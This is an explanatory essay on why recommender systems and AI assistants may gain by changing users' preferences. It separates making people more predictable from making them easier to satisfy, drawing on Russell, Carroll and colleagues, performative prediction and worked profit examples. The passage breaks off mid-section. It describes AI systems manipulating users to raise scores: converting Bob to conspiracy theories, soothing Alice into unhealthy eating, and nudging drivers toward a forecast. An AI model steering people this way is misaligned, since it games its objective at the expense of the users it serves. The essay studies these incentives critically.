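# Making people easier to predict and making people easier to please: two incentives for AI systems to change preferences

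## How a system can gain by changing the person it serves

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a collection too large to look through, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. An AI assistant similarly chooses answers and actions. Engineers build both around an objective, in practice a number they want to be high. For a recommender, that number usually measures engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched. For an assistant, it may come from people's ratings of its replies.

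The number depends as much on the person as on what the system offers, since one viewer will click on a video that another ignores. People's tastes also change, partly because of what they see. So the number can rise either because the system fits its offers more closely to the person or because the person changes so that the offers fit better.

AI safety researchers have worried about the second route for years. They describe it as making people "more predictable" or "easier to satisfy", and they tend to treat the two phrases as equivalent. These are different changes, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

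### Objectives, preference states and horizons

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the usual recommender setup with a small mathematical model. At each step t, the recommender shows the person a slate, or short list of items, and the person picks one. The model represents the chosen item as a list of numbers, x_t, and the person's current preferences as another list of the same length, u_t. The value the person gets from the item is u_tᵀx_t, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the first entry stands for football and the second for cookery, someone whose preferences are (3, 1) gets 3 from a pure football video and 1 from a pure cookery video. The slate also affects the person's internal state, so u may be slightly different at the next step.

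A standard engagement score does not measure changes in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

A person's preference state is whatever in them, at a given time, determines how they value what a system offers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this the cognitive state and includes beliefs and emotions in it as well as tastes. Others draw the boundary more narrowly. In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about keeping control of AI, Russell (2019) separates preference change from what he calls preference update. If someone tries durian for the first time and loves it, that is an update, because they have learned about a preference they already had. Preference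 change happens through some process other than evidence, with drugs and brain surgery as his extreme cases. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* makes a similar distinction. A recommender can introduce someone to a new YouTube channel, and so win clicks on the follow-up videos, without changing what the person wants. The distinction may matter a great deal for deciding whether anyone has wronged the viewer. But the recommender gets the same clicks either way, so the broader notion of preference state suits the question of what an objective rewards.

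The optimization horizon is the number of future steps of reward a system takes into account when it acts. A system with a horizon of one, which researchers call myopic, picks whatever will score best right now. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but by 2022 Carroll and colleagues saw a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement, typically through reinforcement learning. In that method, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that score well.

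It also matters whose preferences do the scoring. A click comes from the person as they are at the moment of clicking, so a system that adds up clicks over time judges each step by the preferences in force at that step. In their 2024 paper Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and write it as

U_RT = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where a_t is the system's action, s_t and s_t+1 are the situation before and after it, θ_t is the preference state, and R_θt is the value that a person in that state puts on the step. The trouble sits in the subscript on R. If the system's actions can move θ, the sum can grow because the judge has changed.

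In their example, a system can at each step show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy (rule for choosing actions) is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although at the outset he would have wanted never to see the material.

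An objective creates an incentive to change preferences when every policy that scores best under it makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. In the notation of the 2024 paper, P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop) for every optimal policy π*, where ξ^θ is the whole path of preference states and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If even one optimal policy leaves that development unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition covers change in any direction, so it applies whether Bob becomes more predictable, less demanding, or neither.

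Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version of Bob's story. Suppose a person has two preference states, one action moves them irreversibly from the first to the second, and nothing is random. If the long-run average reward attainable after the move is higher than the best attainable without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to make the move once the horizon is long enough. This is because the system gives up reward only once to change the person and gains more at every step afterwards.

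Short horizons are not always safe. The same paper gives the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement at once but later erodes their trust in the recommendations. A myopic system chooses clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it because it accounts for the later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore makes some kinds of influence possible and removes the incentive for others, and no choice of horizon eliminates them all.

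### Why no intention is needed

All of this can happen without the system intending to change anyone. Russell writes that the algorithms that optimize clicks on social media cannot reason about human behaviour and do not, in any meaningful sense, even know that humans exist. Earlier in the book, he does write that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity", which may suggest intent.

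These systems have a score and a great many trials. Suppose one sequence of recommendations changes people so that they click more a month later, and another sequence does not. A training process that strengthens whatever preceded high scores will strengthen the first sequence. It can do this without any concept of a taste or a person, as long as some record lets the later clicks count in favour of the earlier choices.

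In an endnote, Russell specifies which algorithms have this effect. He writes that reinforcement learning does, and so do bandit algorithms (simpler methods that learn by trial which option works best) if they represent the user's state. A history of the user's interactions is enough for that. A simple supervised learner, which only fits its predictions to past data, may not have the effect. He makes an exception for supervised learners that run inside an A/B test, where a company shows two versions of a product to two groups and keeps the better one. This exception makes sense because the company will keep version B if it wins partly by changing its users during the test, even if nobody there knows why it won.

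Changing people is worthwhile for a system only if the benefits outweigh the losses and effort involved. In Bob's case, one bad step led to an unlimited run of good ones, but Carroll and colleagues chose those numbers. Russell gives a reason to expect the losses and effort to be small in practice. Changing what people do by changing their circumstances, with money or threats, is expensive and hard for a computer. He thinks changing their expectations and objectives is much easier for a machine that is in contact with them for hours every day and controls much of what they read and watch. His argument shows that such a machine has the means to change people, but not how strongly today's systems do so.

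### One example, two explanations

The best-known statement of the worry is in the first chapter of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He argues that the way for a social media algorithm to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents, is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present things they like to click on. A more predictable user can be fed items they are likely to click on, and he writes that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. He blames this process for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. He cites no measurement of users for any of these claims (his one note to the passage is about types of algorithm). A blogger who asked for evidence accepted the mechanism in principle but doubted that it was already at work.

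In a parenthetical remark, Russell grants that there may be some category of articles that die-hard centrists are likely to click on, but he finds it hard to imagine what it would be. Yet a die-hard centrist may be entirely predictable, since she may ignore every partisan article she is shown. She is a poor user for the algorithm because few of the available articles interest her. The remark therefore brings the problem of satisfying her into an argument that is presented as being about predicting her.

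About 235 pages later, Russell explicitly gives the other explanation, that an intelligent machine might set out to modify human preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". He then refers the reader back to the first chapter's example of click-through optimization, but does not mention that it now illustrates a different reason.

Both wordings passed into the technical literature. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an extended abstract by Carroll and co-authors for the RecSys conference on recommender systems, gives "changing preferences in ways that make users more predictable" as its example of manipulation. The fuller 2022 conference paper uses "easier to satisfy" instead. The 2024 paper also uses that phrase and cites Russell's book, whose later chapter does make that claim. The book already had both phrases in 2019, and the publisher's page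 for the 2021 abstract includes a video description in which the system shifts preferences so that they are "more easy to satisfy". The sources therefore do not support reading the change between the 2021 and 2022 abstracts as a sign that the group had noticed a problem with predictability and moved on to a better formulation.

The later papers say more about what the second phrase means. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons why one set of preferences might be easier to satisfy than another. More content may be available for it, or a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a weak one. Neither reason involves prediction. The opening example of the 2024 paper is similar. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. The designers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction,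 and in training, soothing her worries scored better than continually encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She has become easier to please, but nothing in the example suggests that her choices have become easier to predict.

Readers of the book also mix the two claims. The blogger picked up the phrase about predictability and argued that making people more predictable is hard. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a newcomer's summary of the last third of the book, where the second phrase appears, raises the question of how anyone can be sure that a machine will not make preferences easier to satisfy. On one discussion forum, a person trying to trace the claim about preferences that are easier to predict gave as an example a passage about views that are easier to satisfy. The podcast notes of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation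 that interviewed Russell about the book, give another version, in which YouTube's recommender reportedly nudged users towards extreme views because that "made it easier to keep them". Keeping a user is not quite the same as pleasing or predicting one, though it may well depend on both.

### The opera-goer and her neighbour

Two imaginary customers of a video service show how the two incentives differ. The first watches every live broadcast from one opera house, and nothing else satisfies her. The service can already predict what she will watch without error, so it cannot make her more predictable. But she is expensive to serve, because the rights to each broadcast cost far more than a film from the archive. If she came to enjoy old recordings as well, the service could satisfy her for much less, but its forecasts would probably get worse, since she might choose either on a given night.

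Her neighbour is easy to please because he is content with almost anything in the archive. Given ten old films, he will take one and enjoy it. His choice depends on a passing whim that his viewing history doesn't reveal, so the best forecast is right only about one time in ten. If he fell into the habit of always taking the first film on the list, the forecast would be right every time, but he would be no easier to please than before.

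## The two properties defined and told apart

### Predictability

A forecaster who has seen only the neighbour's viewing history can predict which of ten films he will choose about one time in ten, at best. That accuracy depends on the forecaster's information, the number of films and the question being asked, as well as on the neighbour. If the question is whether he will watch anything at all, the forecast is right every night. A friend who spoke to him that afternoon might predict the film correctly more than one time in ten.

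So a claim that someone has become more predictable only makes sense for a stated forecaster, with stated information, facing a stated set of offers. Predictability is how small the error of the best forecast can be under those conditions. Statisticians measure the error with a loss function, which sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) uses the name generalized entropy for the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve, and defines a conditional version for a forecaster who sees some evidence first. In symbols,

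H(Y | I) = min_f E[ℓ(f(I), Y)]

where Y is the person's choice, I is the forecaster's information, f is a rule for turning that information into a forecast, and ℓ is the loss. The lower this number, the more predictable the person.

The usual loss for predicting clicks is log loss. The forecaster gives a probability for each outcome and receives a penalty of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0 bits if q was 1, 1 bit if q was one half, and 3.3 bits if q was one tenth. The forecaster minimises its expected loss by giving the true probabilities, and that minimum is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. With ten equally likely films, the neighbour's entropy is about 3.3 bits.

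### Noise, volatility and ignorance

A forecast of people's choices can fail for largely unrelated reasons. People choose partly at random even when their preferences stay the same (choice noise). Their preferences also change (preference volatility). And the forecaster may not know much about them.

Engineers who predict clicks assume that users' choices are noisy. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), a paper about search advertising, describes click records as random because they reflect "noisy responses from users", so its models predict a probability instead of a yes or no. Carroll and colleagues (2022) give a formula for the noise, in which the probability that a person with preferences u picks item x from a slate is proportional to e^(β·uᵀx), multiplied by how common that type of item is on the slate. A higher β makes choices less random. If a slate holds two films and one is worth 1 unit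 more to the viewer, the viewer picks each film half the time at β = 0, but picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4. A separate part of the model determines how u changes from one step to the next, so noise and volatility can vary independently.

If people give the same film different ratings on different occasions, no recommender system can predict their ratings exactly. Researchers call the limit this noise puts on accuracy the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the barrier itself varies from one round of ratings to the next, so a test can't reliably rank excellent systems that are close to it. Measured error may therefore fall slightly by chance, without any change in the system or its users.

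Psychologists have a way to separate noise from volatility in choices between gambles. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials. If someone answers the same question in two ways within one block, the reversal is treated as random error. A reversal between blocks may also reflect a change in true preferences. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) is a program that fits this theory to data, and *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the theory to preferences that drift at random over time, with response errors on top. The distinction between noise and volatility depends on the length of a block. If blocks last an hour, a whim that comes and goes within ten minutes will look like noise.

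The forecaster's ignorance is different because it can shrink without any change in the person. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that a better model improved the forecasts. The model combined two standard methods, decision trees and logistic regression, and outperformed either one alone by over 3%. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, isolates ignorance in a small model where most people are of a majority type and a fraction α are of a minority type. Each type likes one item, and the system sees each person's type only through a noisy signal. Haupt says explicitly that the noise is an error in measuring preferences, not a random shock to what people want.

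Suppose α is 10% and the signal is worthless. The best a system can do is recommend the majority item to everyone, which pleases 90% of people and never pleases the rest. A forecaster with the same signal has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each person's taste, even though everyone's taste is stable. Haupt also proves that if the measurement error is symmetric between the types, the minority item's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of the population. With bell-shaped errors, and short of extreme levels of noise, the item's share falls or stays level as the errors grow. So recommendations can become more uniform without anyone's taste changing.

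A made-up case shows how the three sources add up. Each evening a man is offered a comedy and a thriller, and he wants one of them. On nine evenings in ten he wants the same genre as the evening before, and on nine in ten he picks the one he wants.

- A forecaster who knows what he wants tonight is right 90% of the time and faces 0.47 bits of uncertainty. All of it is choice noise.
- A forecaster who knows only what he wanted last night is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and faces 0.68 bits. Volatility accounts for the extra 0.21.
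- A forecaster who knows nothing about him faces a full bit. Ignorance accounts for the last 0.32.

If θ_t is his preference state tonight and θ_t−1 his state last night, the general form is

H(Y | I) = H(Y | θ_t) + [H(Y | θ_t−1) − H(Y | θ_t)] + [H(Y | I) − H(Y | θ_t−1)]

with noise, volatility and ignorance in that order. The split works when the forecaster's information is all about the past, as a viewing history is. It counts volatility only so far as the movement comes as a surprise. A man who wanted comedies and thrillers on strictly alternate nights would have very unstable preferences, and they would add nothing to the error of anyone who knew the pattern.

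The block method also works on him. He gives two different answers 18% of the time when asked twice in one evening, and about 24% of the time when asked on two successive evenings. The difference comes from volatility.

Only noise and volatility are facts about the person. When Russell worries about a system that makes people more predictable, he must mean that it lowers one of these, since lowering the forecaster's ignorance is just learning. But we can't tell from the record of a system's errors whether it has learned about its users or the users have changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) says this becomes difficult to know when systems keep retraining on their users' behaviour.

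### Cheap satisfiability

Cheap satisfiability is how little a system or its operator has to give up to bring a person to a given level of satisfaction. For example, they might pay licence fees, use computing time or fill a place on the screen that could have gone to another item.

Like predictability, how easy someone is to please can change while the person stays the same. If the opera house halved its fees, the opera-goer would become cheaper to satisfy even though her taste hadn't changed. To find out whether a system has made someone easier to please, one therefore has to hold the catalogue and its prices fixed and compare what the person's old and new preferences would cost to meet.

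If prices stay fixed, a person can become cheaper to satisfy in three ways. They may come to want something that costs less to supply. Their acceptance range, the set of offers they will take, may widen. Or the intensity of their preferences may rise, so that they yield more value or engagement when they get what they want.

The opera-goer example illustrates the difference between a lower cost and a wider range. If she gave up live opera for archive films, she would be just as choosy, but her preferred option would be cheaper to provide. If she came to like archive films as well as live opera, her range would be wider, and how much the service saved would depend on which it offered her.

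Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy. One is that more content is available, which reduces the effort of finding a suitable item. The other is that the taste is stronger, which is a difference in intensity. Neither reason concerns acceptance range, and their model cannot represent it because the simulated person must always pick something from the slate, and therefore can't be hard to please in the everyday sense of turning things down. Carroll and colleagues concede that the forced choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

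Intensity can be misleading because an objective may measure engagement rather than satisfaction. Someone who watches twice as long but enjoys it no more has become more valuable to a system that counts minutes, but not necessarily easier to satisfy.

### Where the two meet

Acceptance range affects predictability directly when the forecast is only about whether the person will accept an offer or refuse it. If they accept with probability p, the entropy is

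h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits again at p = 0.9. Imagine someone who starts out refusing nine offers in ten and gradually becomes less demanding. Until they accept half of what they see, each step makes them harder to predict. After that, each step makes them easier to predict. By the time they accept nine offers in ten they are exactly as predictable as they were at the start, and the system gets nine times as many acceptances.

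At the extreme, a person who refuses everything has an entropy of 0. A forecaster who always predicted "refuse" would always be right, but a system couldn't earn anything from this person. Russell's die-hard centrist, who ignores one partisan article after another, is close to this case.

The way companies report forecast error can hide such movements. *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on scaling very large recommender systems, uses a measure called normalized entropy, which divides a model's log loss by h(p) for the overall click rate p. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts the average rate for everyone scores 1. The measure is designed to let engineers compare datasets with different click rates. But if everyone's acceptance rate rose from 50% to 90%, a model that predicted the average for everyone would score 1 before and after, although its log loss had fallen from 1 bit to 0.47.

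Intensity can affect predictability too. In the choice formula of Carroll and colleagues, β and u appear only as a product, so a person who comes to care four times as much about everything makes the same choices as one whose β has quadrupled. In the example of the two films, either change raises the share of choices that go to the better film from 73% to 98% and cuts the entropy from 0.84 bits to 0.13. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which change has happened, but only the viewer who cares more gets four times the value from each film.

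This works only against choice noise. If the forecast fails because nobody knows what the person will want tonight, stronger wants don't help.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a system offers a person one item a day. Each item costs the system 1 unit, whether or not the person accepts it, and the system receives 10 units if they do. At the start, the person wants item A on half of all days and item B on the other half, and accepts only the item they want. The system can't tell in advance which one that will be, so whichever it offers, its average profit is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units a day. If it knew each day which item the person wanted, its profit would be 10 − 1 = 9 units a day.

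Now change the person in one respect at a time.

| The person | Earned by guessing | Earned with the wish known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A or B with equal odds (the start) | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Always wants A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Wants one of two free items, with equal odds | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Accepts A or B alike | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Yields 20 instead of 10 on accepting | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Always wants an item that costs 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

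Three different changes raise earnings from 4 to 9, so we can't tell from the earnings alone which one occurred. When the person comes to always want A, the uncertainty about their wish falls from 1 bit to 0. When their intensity doubles, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the system still guesses wrong on half of all days, but it earns more because each success is worth more.

The bottom row is the clearest case of a person becoming more predictable without the system earning more. The person goes from completely unpredictable (between two options) to completely predictable, but the system still earns 4. It gains 5 by never guessing wrong and loses 5 because the item costs more. With the free items, by contrast, the person costs less to satisfy but is no more predictable.

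### What a correct forecast is worth

Decision theorists call the last column of the table the value of perfect information. It is the difference between the best average result someone can get when they learn the facts before acting and the best they can get when they must act first:

VPI = E[max_a payoff(a, Y)] − max_a E[payoff(a, Y)]

where a is the action and Y is, in this case, what the person wants. *Information value theory*, an early paper on the subject, derives such values by considering probabilities and economic stakes together, and it is the stakes that a measure in bits leaves out. The value is never negative, since one can always ignore what one has learned. It is zero whenever the same action would be best regardless of the facts. A Stanford lecture slide headed *Value-of-Information* gives the rule in one line: information has no value "if you will not change your decision".

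The formula multiplies the chance of a wrong guess by the loss from each one. At the start of the example, the system is wrong half the time and loses 10 units per wrong guess, so the value is 5. Making the person predictable has value only when both numbers are above zero. *Solutions to preference manipulation*, which repeats Russell's claim, says that a recommender can get better at its job of predicting users by making them more predictable. That is true almost by definition, but it doesn't mean the recommender will earn more.

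The same column also shows the effect of adding a fixed habit to one of the other changes. Habit here means only that the person always wants the same item, though psychologists use the word more narrowly. If two items have the same price and the person always wants the same one, the system can't guess wrong, so it earns as much as it would if it knew what the person wanted.

The habit alone raises earnings by 5 units, and free items alone raise them by 1. Together they raise earnings by 6, to 10. An item's price doesn't affect how much is lost on a wrong guess, so neither change alters the gain from the other.

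Intensity and a habit reinforce each other. Each alone adds 5 to the system's earnings, but together they add 15, bringing the total to 19. This is because the habit prevents wrong guesses, which lose twice as much when 20 units are at stake instead of 10. A system that has made someone keener therefore has more reason than before to make them predictable, and vice versa.

By contrast, the habit adds nothing once the person has a wider acceptance range. If the person accepts either A or B, there are no wrong guesses left for the habit to prevent. Each change alone adds 5, and both together still add only 5, for earnings of 9. A system that can make people undemanding therefore gains nothing by also making them predictable.

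Another case separates learning about people from steering them, which means improving the result by changing them. Suppose A still costs 1 but B costs 3. A system that learns each day's wish earns 9 on some days and 7 on others, averaging 8. A system that gets the person to want A every day earns 9. Steering can therefore be worth more than perfect information, but the extra unit comes from A's lower cost, not from better forecasting. A system that can instil a habit can also choose one that costs less to satisfy, which is probably one reason the two changes are so easy to confuse.

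### When a wrong guess costs little

Some of these results are sensitive to the terms of the example. If the system paid for an item only when the person accepted it, it would earn 4.5 at the start, 5 with free items, 9 with a habit and 10 with both. Free items and the habit would then reinforce each other slightly, because the habit would lead to more acceptances and free items would make each one cost less.

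The limit of one offer a day matters much more. Suppose the system can show both A and B for a cost of 2, and the person takes the one they want. The system then earns 10 − 2 = 8 without knowing which one the person wants that day. Perfect information would raise this to 9, so it is worth 1 instead of 5, and a habit is also worth 1.

The combinations change too. With two free items, the system shows both and earns the full 10, so a habit adds nothing. With an intensity of 20, it earns 18, and a habit raises that to 19, so intensity no longer makes the habit more valuable. Only the combination with a wider acceptance range works as it did before.

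When a habit forms gradually, the person can become more predictable without the system earning more. Suppose the person wants A with probability q, which starts at 0.5. Showing A alone earns 10q − 1, which beats the 8 from showing both only when q is above 0.9. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the uncertainty about what the person wants falls from 1 bit to 0.47, but the system earns no more than before. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) describes the general reason. If someone has a limited number of sensible actions, each one is best over a range of beliefs, and information that doesn't move them out of that range is worthless.

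The opera-goer's neighbour is in this position. The service can easily show him all ten films, and it benefits equally whichever he picks, so it loses almost nothing by being wrong nine times in ten. Real feeds lie somewhere in between. They show several items at once, so a single wrong guess matters little, but their collections are far too large to show in full. A service that automatically plays one next video is closer to the original example.

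One could argue that predictability should be measured by the losses that errors cause the system, rather than by log loss. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* gives mathematical support for this by showing that almost any decision problem can be rewritten as a rule for scoring forecasts, with the same generalized entropy as the original problem. But if the loss is simply lost profit, then anything that raises profit counts as making the person more predictable, and free items would do so by lowering a price.

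A better version of the objection measures unpredictability by the expected loss from not knowing the facts. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals that loss in some decision problem. In the worked example, the loss is the value of perfect information. By this measure, only one of the three ways of making a person easier to please also counts as making them more predictable. A wider acceptance range lowers the value from 5 to 0, but free items leave it at 5. Higher intensity raises it to 10, so a person who has become more rewarding to serve counts as less predictable.

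Log loss has the advantage of not changing when prices do. It is also closer to what some systems are for. According to *Kunlun*, production systems use predicted click probabilities directly in advertising auctions and in pacing advertisers' budgets, so an inaccurate probability can cost money even if it doesn't change which item the person sees.

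## Which objectives reward which change

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some systems are scored on how accurately they forecast people's behavior. A better model can raise that score, but a forecast can also affect what happens. If a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, it will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such forecasts performative. It also gives the example of recommendations, which shape people's preferences and so what they consume.

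Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change it (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. They asked whether a forecaster who influences events can be right at all. The newer work adds the possibility that this influence can make the forecaster more accurate.

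The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write θ for the model, but m keeps it apart from the preference state. D(m) is the distribution of data that people produce once model m is in use, and ℓ(z; m) is the model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

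PR(m) = E[ℓ(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m)

The model appears twice here, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Let m₀ be the model in use now, and let Risk(m, D) be the average loss of m on data from D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then split the performative risk of a new model as follows:

PR(m) = Risk(m, D(m₀)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(m₀))]

The term before the bracket is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss that results from people responding to the new model, and making it negative is steering. The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it shows that there are "two ways to be good at prediction".

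Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A model sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + mX. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εmX, where μ is how much the feature matters regardless of the forecast and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. Under squared error, the best model for a coin that ignores forecasts is m = μ. When the coin does respond, the model with the lowest performative risk is m = μ/(1 − 2ε).

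Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and consider the cases where X is +1. A model trained only on the undisturbed coin forecasts a 70% chance of heads, and using that forecast raises the true chance to 74%. The model with the lowest performative risk forecasts 83%, which raises the true chance to 77%. The second forecast is further from the true chance it produces, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.194) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to forecast.

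### When accuracy rewards steering

Whether training finds the exaggerated forecast depends on the method. Many engineers respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest batch. In the coin example, this settles at m = μ/(1 − ε), where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Its squared error is 0.188, so it captures most, but not all, of the gain from steering. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that in other cases retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk, even if the loss function is well behaved and people respond only slightly.

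To get the full gain, a developer has to anticipate how people will respond. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists randomized experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of people's responses as ways to do this. This fits Russell's endnote, in which a plain supervised learner may not change people's preferences but an A/B test brings that effect back.

The measure of accuracy also matters. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The stable coin forecast meets this standard, but the exaggerated one doesn't. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, no matter how outcomes respond to them. This holds even for multicalibration, a stricter standard that also requires the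 forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups. He also proves that a forecaster can fully meet the standard and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

Suppose a viewer always clicks on items that a site shows him with a forecast of 100%, and clicks half the time on items it shows him with a forecast of 50%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Calibration gives the site no reason to choose between them, while squared error rewards it for making him click every time instead of at random. An objective can therefore require honest forecasts without rewarding anyone for making people more predictable.

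### "More predictable" and "more profitable"

Hardt and colleagues apply these ideas to firms. They write that a firm that accounts for how people respond can choose to steer them "towards more predictable behavior". In their abstract, they write that powerful firms benefit from steering people "towards more profitable behavior".

Their introduction treats the two together, describing a platform that steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict and to make money from. The platform could reward video makers for being consistent, so that the size of their audience becomes more predictable. Or it could recommend addictive videos, which keep viewers watching for longer. Only the first example needs prediction, because a viewer who can't stop watching is worth more to the platform whether or not they are easier to predict.

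The formal results in *Performative Power* assume that the firm's objective is accuracy, though a remark extends the distinction between learning and steering to any objective. Later readers have each kept only one part of this claim. For example, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes the firms' power as the ability to steer people towards more profitable outcomes and does not mention predictability.

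Hardt and colleagues also put a ceiling on what a firm can gain by steering. They define its performative power P as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any model open to it (measuring P is a separate problem). Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Then

PR(m_learn) ≤ PR(m_best) + 4LP

where m_learn is the best model for data that people produced under some earlier model, and m_best is the model with the lowest performative risk.

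The factor of 4 arises because comparing m_learn with m_best involves switching the data each model is evaluated on once, between its own data and the old data. Under any model, people's data stay within an average distance P of where they are today, so the data under any two models are at most 2P apart. Each switch can therefore change a model's loss by at most 2LP, and the two switches together by at most 4LP.

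If a firm cannot change people, P is zero and the firm can only learn. Hardt and colleagues find that P falls to zero for both firms in a simplified market where two firms offer identical services, and that a monopolist has the most power when it can treat each person differently. With a suitable loss function, a low P also limits how far a firm can steer people towards profit. A low P is therefore reassuring about both kinds of change, though we cannot tell from a high P which kind to expect.

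### Pushing people towards the forecast

In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) describe a more direct method, which they call predict-then-modify. A platform forecasts what someone will do, pushes them towards doing it, and then compares the forecast with what they did.

In their fictitious scenario, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app at the wheel. The platform picks a sample of drivers and gives the insurer a forecast of each one's app use in seven days' time. During those seven days, a reinforcement learning program varies each driver's notifications and is rewarded for keeping the driver's app use close to the forecast. The insurer sees that the forecasts were accurate and buys the product. But the drivers with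 high forecasts have become more dangerous, which is bad for them and for the insurer.

Shmueli and Tafti work out where the improvement comes from. The expected squared error for a person with given characteristics normally has three parts:

σ² + Bias² + Var

σ² is the noise in the person's behaviour. Bias is the gap between their true average and the model's average forecast. Var is the instability of a model that has learned from limited data. If the platform also pushes the person, the error becomes

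σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var

where σ̃² is the noise that remains and CATE (the conditional average treatment effect) is the average change in behaviour that the push causes.

Suppose a driver opens the app 20 times a day on average, but the forecast is 15. If σ² is 9 and Var is 1, the expected error is 9 + (20 − 15)² + 1 = 35. If the platform sends fewer notifications and the driver's average drops to 15, the expected error falls to 10. If the platform also times the notifications so that his daily count varies less, and σ̃² drops to 4, the expected error falls to 5.

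Only the drop in noise makes the driver more predictable, if predictability means the error of the best possible forecast. A better model would have forecast 20, with the same noise of 9. Cutting his app use to 15 hides the model's mistake. Shmueli and Tafti note that behaviour modification can mask poor predictive performance, and that any push in the right direction reduces the model's error as long as it is smaller than twice the bias. An accuracy objective therefore rewards moving people towards the existing forecasts, even when this makes them no more predictable.

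The push also need not last beyond the day of the comparison. Shmueli and Tafti assume that it works through the person's mental state, such as their mood or thoughts, so it counts as a change of preference state in the broad sense, but it may leave the person's tastes unchanged. They explain how the scheme would work and write that they are not offering new evidence of what platforms do.

### An hour of viewing

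*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) compares an accuracy objective with an extreme alternative, for an outcome y that is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The accuracy objective is squared error, (ŷ − y)², which depends only on the gap between the forecast ŷ and the outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. The alternative is the loss 1 − y, which does not depend on the forecast and falls only when there are more good outcomes.

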